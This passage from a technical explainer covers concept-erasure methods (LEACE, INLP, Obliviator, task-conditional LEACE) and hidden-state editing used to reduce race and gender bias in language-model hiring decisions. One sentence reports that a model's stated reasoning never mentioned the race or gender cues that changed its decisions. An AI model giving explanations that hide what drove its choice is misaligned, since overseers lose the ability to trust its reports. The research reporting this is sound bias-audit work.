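The means are (0, 1) for A and (0, −1) for B, so δ is (0, 2). The covariance matrix has the rows (1, 1) and (1, 2), and its inverse has the rows (2, −1) and (−1, 1). So δᵀΣ⁻¹ is (−2, 2) and δᵀΣ⁻¹δ is 4. For the point (1, 2), the fraction is (−2 + 4) / 4 = 0.5, so LEACE subtracts half of δ, which is (0, 1), and the result is (1, 1).

The second coordinate was originally the first coordinate plus 1 in group A and the first coordinate minus 1 in group B. Mean projection deletes the whole second coordinate, while LEACE deletes only the part that depends on the group. Both methods give the groups identical points. Mean projection moves two points by 2 and leaves the other two in place, an average squared change of 2. LEACE moves every point by 1, an average squared change of 1.

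The general argument that the change is minimal works the same way. Linear guarding requires the transformation to cancel δ, but it doesn't determine where the points end up. The best replacement for each coordinate is its closest approximation by a linear combination of the coordinates that is uncorrelated with the property. This is an ordinary least-squares problem, and after whitening, the solution is to drop the direction that correlates with the property and keep the others. Because this is the best choice for each coordinate separately, no other linear transformation that cancels δ (with or without an added constant) has a smaller average squared change, however the coordinates are weighted.

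On BERT's representations of the biographies, removing one direction with LEACE reduced a linear gender classifier to chance accuracy. Removing 100 directions with INLP had not. When Belrose and colleagues applied an existing occupation classifier to the changed vectors, its accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the gap between women and men fell from 19.8 points to 8.4. But when they retrained the classifier on the changed vectors, the gap rose again to 15.8 points.

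The gap is possible even though the retrained classifier was still linear and the vectors were still linearly guarded, because the guarantee concerns averages over all women and all men. It implies that the average score for *nurse* is the same for both groups, but it doesn't cover the gap between women who are nurses and men who are nurses.

### What equal means leave behind

In another example, group one has points at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and group two has points at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both means are (0, 0), so the group is linearly guarded by Belrose and colleagues' definition, and LEACE leaves all four points unchanged. Yet the product of the two coordinates is 1 for every point in group one and −1 for every point in group two, so it still identifies the group.

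A neural network can distinguish the two groups without multiplying x by y. One hidden unit can compute x + y and another −x − y, with both replacing negative results with zero. Their outputs add up to 2 for group one and 0 for group two. A small network can still use this kind of information after INLP or mean projection.

The four points also show a difference between the two definitions. The line x + y = 1 separates (1, 1) from the other three points. A classifier that assigns only that point to group one is right three times out of four, compared with 50% for guessing. The group is therefore guarded in terms of loss but not accuracy. In practice the difference is often harmless, because a classifier trained in the usual way minimises a convex loss and would make the same guess for every point here. But the difference explains why Haghighatkhah and colleagues, who counted misclassifications,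 worried that a few extreme points could distort the means. They proposed a version based on a kind of median, but it takes too long to compute in 300 dimensions.

### Erasing non-linear information

An obvious remedy is to add coordinates, such as the product xy, and apply a linear method to the longer vectors. Several researchers have done this with kernels, functions that stand in for a very large number of added coordinates. Belrose and colleagues note that erasure designed for one kernel doesn't work well for others. They conjecture that blocking every non-linear classifier without destroying useful information is infeasible unless one knows in detail how the data were generated. In the worst case, the vectors could contain the property in encrypted form.

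Obliviator, the method that Akbari and colleagues developed, aims to make the vectors statistically independent of the property. If it succeeds, no classifier of any kind can do better than guessing. To measure dependence, the method uses the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which for n vectors is

HSIC = (1/n²) trace(K H L H)

K is a table of how similar each vector is to each other vector, L is the same table for their labels, and H subtracts the averages. The HSIC is large if vectors with the same label tend to be similar. The measure of similarity determines what the HSIC can detect. For the four points above, with labels of 1 and −1, the HSIC is 0 if similarity is the dot product of two vectors, and 2 if it is the square of the dot product. Obliviator uses a similarity that decreases with distance. Given unlimited data, the HSIC is then zero only if the vectors and the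 property are completely independent.

The method alternates between two steps. It first trains a small neural network to transform the vectors so that their HSIC with the property falls, while their HSIC with the original vectors and any task labels stays high. It then looks for functions of the new vectors that match the information worth keeping and have no covariance with the property, and uses their values as input for the next round. When Akbari and colleagues instead trained a single network in one go, training stalled before the network had removed all the information about the property.

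They tested each stage with three neural networks and seven support vector machines, and used the best result of the ten. On fine-tuned BERT representations, the best earlier method left the property 12 to 14 points more predictable than chance, depending on the dataset. Obliviator reduced its predictability to close to chance.

Testing with ten classifiers was a sensible precaution. In one of Akbari and colleagues' preliminary experiments, neural networks did no better than chance, which would normally count as successful erasure, but a support vector machine was right about 80% of the time. The networks reached the same accuracy once the researchers reduced the number of dimensions, so the information had been there all along and the networks had failed to learn it. With INLP on GloVe, the type of support vector machine that Gonen and Goldberg had used did no better than chance, but a neural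 network recovered gender 85% of the time. Guarding is a claim about every classifier in a class, but an experiment can only try a few, so a failed probe is always weaker evidence than a successful one.

The price of non-linear erasure can be high. Akbari and colleagues took representations of tweets and removed the difference between African American English and Standard American English, which served as a stand-in for race. They then measured how well a classifier could still tell happy tweets from sad ones. In some versions of the data, most happy tweets were in African American English and most sad tweets were in Standard American English:

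| Happy tweets in African American English | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment accuracy before erasure | 75.4% | 75.6% | 74.2% | 72.4% |
| When race is 65% predictable | 74.8% | 72.9% | 68.8% | 64.1% |
| When race is 55% predictable | 74.5% | 69.6% | 62.8% | 57.8% |

When race and sentiment were unrelated, erasure lowered sentiment accuracy by less than one point. At 80% skew, accuracy dropped to 57.8%, not far above chance. INLP had shown a similar pattern on this kind of data, with accuracy falling 1 point in the balanced version and 17 in the most skewed one.

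Akbari and colleagues attribute the greater loss of accuracy to skewed samples, which give a biased estimate of the dependence. A more basic reason is that even perfect erasure limits accuracy when the groups differ. Suppose 80% of one group's tweets and 20% of the other's are happy, and the groups are equally large. If the vectors contain no information about the group, a classifier must label the same share of each group's tweets happy, so it will be wrong about at least 30% of all the tweets.

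How much accuracy is lost also depends on the model. When Obliviator removed gender from representations of the biographies, accuracy on occupations fell only mildly with DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model and more with BERT. Akbari and colleagues suggest that more capable models represent gender and occupation more separately.

Their fairness results raise some doubt that the erasure was complete. If the vectors were independent of gender, a classifier would assign the same share of women and men to each occupation. With BERT, the average difference between these shares fell only from 2.0 to 1.5 percentage points, so the vectors must still have contained some information about gender when they measured the difference.

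Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham also aim for full independence in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, released in October 2026.

### When the property and the task go together

Independence may be the wrong goal, however. He, Li and colleagues proved in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (November 2026) that erasure over a whole population conflicts with erasure among people who have the same task label. They worked with images, but the proof applies to any vectors.

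Their main example is a hospital that wants to share vectors made from chest X-rays so others can train systems to detect a collapsed lung. The vectors shouldn't reveal whether a patient has a chest tube, because a tube is evidence of past treatment. But doctors use chest tubes to treat collapsed lungs. In the data, 88% of patients with a tube had a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without.

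A linear score might average 1 for patients with a collapsed lung and 0 for the others, and reveal nothing else about tubes. It averages 0.88 for patients with a tube and 0.11 for those without one. Because the means differ, the vectors aren't linearly guarded for tubes. Lowering the score of every patient with a tube by 0.77 would guard them, since both averages would then be 0.11. But among patients with a collapsed lung, those with a tube would now average 0.23 and those without would average 1, so the score would reveal the tube to anyone who knows the diagnosis.

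In general, let g₁ and g₀ be the average scores for the two diagnoses, and assume again that the score reveals nothing about the tube beyond the diagnosis. The averages for patients with and without a tube then differ by

β (g₁ − g₀)

where β is the difference between the two percentages, here 0.88 − 0.11 = 0.77. Linear guarding over all patients requires this to be zero. If β isn't zero, g₁ has to equal g₀, and the score is useless for diagnosis. So if the property and the task are associated, linear guarding can't hold both over everyone and within each diagnosis, unless the vectors lose their linear signal for the task.

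The same conflict affects non-linear erasure. If the vectors are fully independent of the tube but still contain information about the diagnosis, then anyone who knows the diagnosis can learn something about the tube from the vectors.

Independence can fail to protect a property even when β is zero. In the four-point example, each group has one point at 1 and one at −1 on the second coordinate, so someone who sees only that coordinate learns nothing about the group, but someone who also knows the first can work out the group exactly.

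He and colleagues tested this on 19,237 X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand, using vectors from RAD-DINO, a model trained on chest X-rays. They measured results by the probability that a classifier gives a higher score to a random patient who has the condition than to one who doesn't, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect:

| | Original | LEACE | Task-conditional LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
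| Collapsed lung, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Chest tube, all patients | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Chest tube, same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Chest tube, same diagnosis, linear classifier | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |

LEACE passed the usual checks, but the vectors still held information about tubes beyond what the diagnosis gives. On the data used to fit LEACE, a linear classifier for tubes scored exactly 0.5, as the theorem guarantees. On new data, the best classifier scored 0.771 among patients with the same diagnosis. Its score over all patients was 0.804, below the 0.886 possible from the diagnosis alone, which made the vectors seem to add nothing. LEACE also made collapsed lungs much harder for a linear classifier to detect, especially in patients with a tube.

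The remedy from He and colleagues, task-conditional LEACE, changes one term of the LEACE formula, the projection P. It now projects onto two directions, which are the whitened differences between patients with and without a tube, taken separately among patients with a collapsed lung and patients without one. This removes linear information about the tube within each diagnosis but keeps the difference that follows from the diagnosis itself. The method needs diagnoses only for the data used to fit it. The loss for linear detection of collapsed lungs shrank from 0.176 to 0.042, and tubes were about as predictable within a diagnosis as after ordinary LEACE.

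As the table shows, that is still quite predictable. Neither version stops a neural network from detecting the tube, and both guarantees are exact only for the data used for fitting. Estimates are also unreliable for the rare combinations, since only 170 of the images showed a tube without a collapsed lung. An older method, which subtracts the tube's average effect from each vector, did even worse, making tubes easier for a neural network to detect among images with the same diagnosis than in the original vectors.

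The second test used photographs of celebrities and 85 pairs of attributes, such as smiling and high cheekbones, with four image models. After LEACE, a linear classifier scored 0.54 to 0.55 on new images, close to chance, but classifiers that were given the task label, including neural networks, scored between 0.86 and 0.90. Task-conditional LEACE helped linear classifiers mainly when the two attributes were strongly associated. Over all 85 pairs, its advantage was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. For weakly associated pairs, it did slightly more damage than ordinary LEACE, probably because it removes two directions instead of one.

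The conflict probably explains much of the biography results. Gender and occupation are associated, so a linear score for *nurse* that has the same average for all women and all men must differ between female and male nurses, unless it is useless for identifying nurses. Belrose and colleagues' retrained classifier had a gap of 15.8 points on vectors that were perfectly guarded in the ordinary sense. Ravfogel and colleagues had already moved towards the conditional version by training each gender classifier on a single occupation.

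Word vectors have no diagnosis or occupation to condition on, so it is harder to say what removal should mean for them. Topic would be a rough equivalent, such as the sports reporting behind several of Gonen and Goldberg's male-leaning words. A conditional test would check whether words' original gender leaning can still be predicted within a single topic, such as sport or medicine. This would separate a gender association from a difference in subject matter, though someone would first have to decide which of those differences are legitimate.

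## Whether removing a direction changes what a language model does

Bolukbasi and colleagues edited a finished table of word vectors, which other people then used in their own systems. In a language model, researchers can edit the hidden states while the model answers a question. They can then compare its answers with and without the edit to see whether the model still treats women and men, or Black and White applicants, differently.

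### Zeroing a component or making it neutral

The procedure has three steps:

1. Run the model on two sets of texts that differ in one property, such as applications from women and applications from men, and record the hidden states.
2. Average the hidden states of each set and subtract one average from the other. Scaled to length 1, the difference is the direction u.
3. While the model processes a new text, change the component of each hidden state v along u, at one layer or at several.

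The simplest way to remove the property is to set the component to zero, as in projection debiasing. But zero isn't necessarily a neutral value. Suppose the hidden states for women average 12 along u and those for men average 8. Zeroing moves every hidden state by about 10, although the groups are only 4 apart, and puts them all in a region the model may never have encountered in training. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, therefore proposed affine concept editing, which moves the component to a chosen reference value b:

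v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

When b is set to the midpoint, 10, a typical hidden state moves by only 2. Marshall and colleagues developed this method, affine editing, to control whether models refuse harmful requests. In one model they tested, zeroing the component produced strings of digits and word fragments, while affine editing produced coherent text.

### Realistic details bring out a gap

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, by Karvonen and Marks (2025), is the most detailed test of this method on social bias. They gave language models 111 real IT résumés and asked whether to interview each candidate. They showed each résumé under different names and pronouns, such as Tamika Williams (she/her) and Todd Baker (he/him), so any difference in interview rates had to come from the signals of race and gender.

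Every prompt contained one of four instructions against bias, ranging in length from a reminder that discrimination is illegal to several paragraphs about fairness. With a simple prompt, the instructions seemed to work. The racial gap, averaged over the four instructions, was below 2 percentage points in each of the four open models.

Karvonen and Marks then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, the gap in Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 points to almost 12. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 7 to 9 points. The gaps favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men, and they remained when the researchers deleted the passages about diversity from Meta's text.

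Asking for a short explanation before the answer reduced the racial gaps in the commercial models to 0 to 4 points. When the prompt also included an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, the gaps were 5 to 8 points. Both tests used an older Claude model. The explanations did not help detect the bias. In one test of Claude 4 Sonnet, the decision on 63 résumés depended on the candidate's apparent race or gender, but the model's reasoning never mentioned either.

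Other audits also suggest that the outcome depends on the wording and on the question:

- *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that the vocabulary of a job posting can trigger both kinds of bias.
- *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (2026) also found an advantage for female and Black candidates, but a penalty for disabled ones.
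- Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, found that older models such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 were more likely to hire women but mostly offered them less pay.
- In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026), hiring rates didn't differ significantly between demographic groups, although steering along a direction for expertise changed the rates.

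The pay result is a reason for caution about any edit that researchers have tested only on interviews.

### What the edit changed

Editing requires access to the hidden states, so Karvonen and Marks could edit only the four open models. They estimated one direction for race and one for gender from short, artificial decision scenarios. Then, for every token at every layer, they used affine editing to move the hidden state's component along each direction to the midpoint between the groups.

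Here are the average racial gaps in percentage points, calculated from their published interview rates. Positive numbers favour Black candidates or, in the last two columns, candidates linked to a historically Black college:

| | Simple prompt | Meta details | Meta, edited | College cue | College, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.5 | 2.1 | −0.5 | 2.3 | 0.3 |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 | 0.2 | 7.6 | −2.1 |
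| Gemma-3 27B | 0.5 | 3.8 | 0.5 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 11.6 | −0.6 | 7.6 | −1.0 |

With details for General Motors and the top-10% instruction, the edit also reduced gaps of 2.5 to 5.7 points to less than 1 point. Karvonen and Marks report that the remaining bias was typically under 1% and always below 2.5%.

Those figures are averages over the four instructions, so gaps in opposite directions cancel out. With the Meta details, the edited Gemma-3 12B favoured Black candidates by 0.5 to 1.8 points under three instructions and White candidates by 2.7 points under the fourth, for an average gap of 0.2 points. The largest gap under any single instruction after editing was 5.4 points, between women and men. Editing still greatly reduced the racial gaps in Gemma-3 12B, which had been between 7 and 13 points under individual instructions.

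The college columns show the study's closest equivalent to the indirect cues that hard debiasing failed to remove. Karvonen and Marks removed the names and added a line saying that the candidate belonged to an alumni network of Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, or of Georgetown or Emory, which are predominantly White. Removing a race direction estimated from entirely different texts eliminated most of the gap, which suggests that the models had inferred race from the college, although colleges also differ in other ways.

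This is better than what hard debiasing achieved with *nurse* and *receptionist*, but the test is easier because the name of a historically Black college is a strong signal of race. Gonen and Goldberg worried about weaker signals, such as *softball* in a résumé, which reveal little separately but may add up. The study did not test such signals, or any indirect cues for gender.

Most models lost little general ability. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the score fell by 0.1 points for Mistral, 0.5 for Gemma-2, 1.1 for Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B. Zeroing the components had worked for Mistral and Gemma-2 in early trials, but it left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers, possibly because their hidden states are exceptionally large.

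The edit also changed the interview rates in ways that the gap between them doesn't show. In Mistral, the rate for White candidates stayed at about 34%, while the rate for Black candidates fell from 46% to 33%. In Gemma-3 12B, the rate rose from 48% to 67% for White candidates and from 59% to 67% for Black candidates. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of bias, but that can't be the whole explanation for Gemma-3 12B, where both groups ended up with a higher rate than either had before. The edit must have affected something else in the decision, perhaps how strict the model is.

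Strengthening a model's representation of race, rather than neutralising it, can also reduce bias. *Aligned but Blind* (2025) reports that models showed less implicit bias in word associations after the hidden states of the words *black* and *white* were replaced with ones from a text that was clearly about race. The proposed explanation is that the models had not represented the words as referring to race, so whatever they had learned about avoiding racial bias didn't apply. Whether it is better to remove a concept or strengthen it may therefore depend on how the model uses it.

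### Retraining away the stereotypes

*Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, by Arzaghi and colleagues, changes the model itself instead of its hidden states. It first asks the model questions such as "Who often has difficulty paying back their loan?" and compares the probabilities of the answers *women* and *men*. The stereotype gap is the difference between these probabilities, so a gap of 0 means that both answers are equally likely.

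The researchers trained each model to make the stereotyped answer less likely and the other answer more likely, with a penalty for any difference between the two probabilities. The penalty was essential, because without it the gap in Gemma reached 1.0, with all the probability on the anti-stereotypical answer. Another term kept the model's predictions on neutral questions close to the original ones.

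They then trained the models to make three kinds of prediction from a person's data, written out as text that included the person's sex. Two tasks were about employment and income, and the third was about credit. The lower three rows show the difference between the shares of women and men who received a positive prediction, in percentage points, before and after the stereotype training:

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 2B | Phi-3 Mini |
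|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotype gap | 0.56 → 0.06 | 0.61 → 0.09 | 0.42 → 0.03 |
| Employment | 5.1 → 4.5 | 4.7 → 3.9 | 7.5 → 7.3 |
| Income | 30.8 → 30.3 | 31.3 → 30.3 | 34.2 → 33.1 |
| Credit | 5.0 → 11.8 | 10.7 → 7.8 | 13.8 → 7.0 |

The difference shrank in eight of nine cases, which is statistically significant (p = 0.019). But the test counts only the number of reductions, not their size. The stereotype gap fell by about 90%, while the difference in predicted income fell by 2% to 3%. The credit results vary a lot, probably because that dataset is small.

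Stereotype training was unlikely to have a large effect on income predictions, because the models learned that task from records that included each person's sex and in which men more often had high incomes, so they could relearn the association. Changing the records helped in one version of the experiment, where a simple classifier used the language model's hidden states as input, much as older systems used word vectors. In that version, stereotype training alone reduced the employment difference from 7–8 points to 5–7. Also adding copies of the records with each person's sex reversed reduced it to about 1.5 points, although the copies did little for models without the stereotype training.

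### When steering is unreliable

A direction that works in one setting may fail in another. In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) searched two small models for subspaces where information about race influences decisions. Replacing the racial information in the subspace with its average across races reduced Gemma 2B's bias by 37–57%. But changing the prompt's format could change how the model represented race, and the subspaces generalised poorly. Karvonen and Marks's method transferred better from artificial scenarios to real résumés, perhaps because they edited every layer or used larger models.

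*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* examines steering, a related method that adds a fixed vector to a model's hidden states. The experiment used Llama 2 7B and 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. For each question, it measured how much the vector raised the score of the intended answer relative to the other one. Steering can raise this relative score on average and still lower it for some questions.

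Two geometric properties of the training examples predicted how well steering would work. One was how closely the differences between paired examples matched the direction of their average, which is the steering vector. Fournier and colleagues asked much the same question about word offsets. If the differences point in many directions, their average represents few of them well.

The other property is how well the two groups separate along the steering vector:

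d′ = difference between the group averages / typical standard deviation within a group

If the two groups' averages are 2 apart and the standard deviation is 0.5, d′ is 4 and the groups hardly overlap. With a standard deviation of 2, d′ is 1, and for bell-shaped groups nearly a third of the examples lie closer to the other group's average. The suggested cause of unreliable steering is that some behaviours don't correspond to a straight direction, so a single vector is too simple to capture them.

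The experiment also estimated a separate vector for each behaviour from each of seven kinds of prompt. The vectors for a given behaviour pointed in different directions but worked about equally well, so finding one effective vector does not show that the behaviour has a single direction.

These results come from adding a vector, and they may not fully apply to affine editing. Adding a vector shifts the component along that direction by the same amount in every prompt, so its final value depends on its starting value. Affine editing sets the component to the same value in every prompt. Marshall and colleagues found that this controlled refusals more consistently, though not completely.

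### Removal as a special case of LEACE

The simplest edit also has a connection to concept erasure. Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026), in *MidSteer*, proved that removing a component by steering is a special case of LEACE, the smallest linear edit that gives two groups equal means. The proof assumes that the hidden states have an average of zero and vary equally and independently in all directions. The mean μ in the two-group formula for LEACE is then zero, and the covariance term Σ⁻¹ drops out. If the group means differ by δ, this leaves

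x − (δ · x / δ · δ) δ = x − (x · u)u

where u is δ scaled to length 1. This is ordinary zeroing.

Real hidden states don't meet the assumptions. In the last layer of GPT-2, nearly all of them point in similar directions, so their average is far from zero. Zeroing the component along δ still gives the groups equal means, but it changes the hidden states more than necessary.

Changing hidden states more than necessary can harm how a model handles unrelated concepts. Gaintseva and colleagues tried to replace toxicity with helpfulness in Llama 2 7B. At a high strength, plain steering didn't reduce toxicity, and a score for how well the model handled four unrelated concepts fell from 8.5 to 3.1 out of 10. Their own method, which accounts for how the hidden states vary, lowered the toxicity score from 0.37 to 0.28 and left the other score unchanged. However, the smallest edit, LEACE, isn't always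 the most effective. In preliminary experiments on refusal by Marshall and colleagues, it gave no better control than their simpler method and often made things worse.

### Fair decisions with the information still there

The edit in the hiring study doesn't generally give the groups equal means. Karvonen and Marks took the difference between the groups and divided each of its numbers by the standard deviation at that position before using it as a direction. This scaling reduced the damage to the Gemma-3 models. It also means the edit follows a direction slightly different from the original difference, so part of that difference remains.

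Suppose hidden states have two numbers, the groups differ by (2, 2), and the standard deviations are 1 and 2. Dividing gives (2, 1). Once the edit has made the groups equal along that direction, they still differ by (−0.4, 0.8). Now compare a decision that depends on the sum of the two numbers with a probe that uses other weights:

| | Weights | Group difference before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
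| Decision | (1, 1) | 4 | 0.4 |
| Probe | (−1, 2) | 2 | 2 |

The edit removes 90% of the gap in decisions, but the probe can still distinguish the groups as well as before. The model's behaviour changes because the decision depends mostly on the edited direction. If a different prompt led the model to use weights closer to the probe's, the gap would return. Editing every layer makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

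A model can also make fair decisions without being edited while its hidden states still encode race. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications to Gemma-3 12B. The applications in each pair differed only in whether the applicant's name was typically Black or White. The model approved 27.13% of the applicants with Black names and 27.27% of those with White names. The average difference between the two groups' hidden states grew from layer to layer until the last layer, where it almost disappeared.

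They then multiplied this difference by 40 and added it to the hidden states of 32 approved White applicants in one of the middle layers. In the most sensitive layers, nearly all the approvals became denials. An equally large change in the opposite direction reversed far fewer approvals for Black applicants, so the size of the change can't be the only cause. In Qwen2.5 14B, decisions for Black applicants were easier to reverse.

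Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that the model retains information about race but suppresses its influence. The equal approval rates and the growing difference support this. The reversals are weaker evidence of a hidden racial bias, because a difference 40 times its normal size doesn't occur in ordinary use. At that strength, even a small part of the vector that has nothing to do with race could decide the outcome.

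Whether the remaining information matters depends on the purpose. An employer who wants equal interview rates can measure them directly, and an edit that equalizes them is enough even if a probe can still detect race. The employer would have to measure them again after any change to the prompt, the model or the kind of job, as the experiment with Meta's careers page shows. A hospital that shares vectors made from its X-rays doesn't know what other people will train on them, so it can't rely on such a test and needs a guarantee that the information has been removed.
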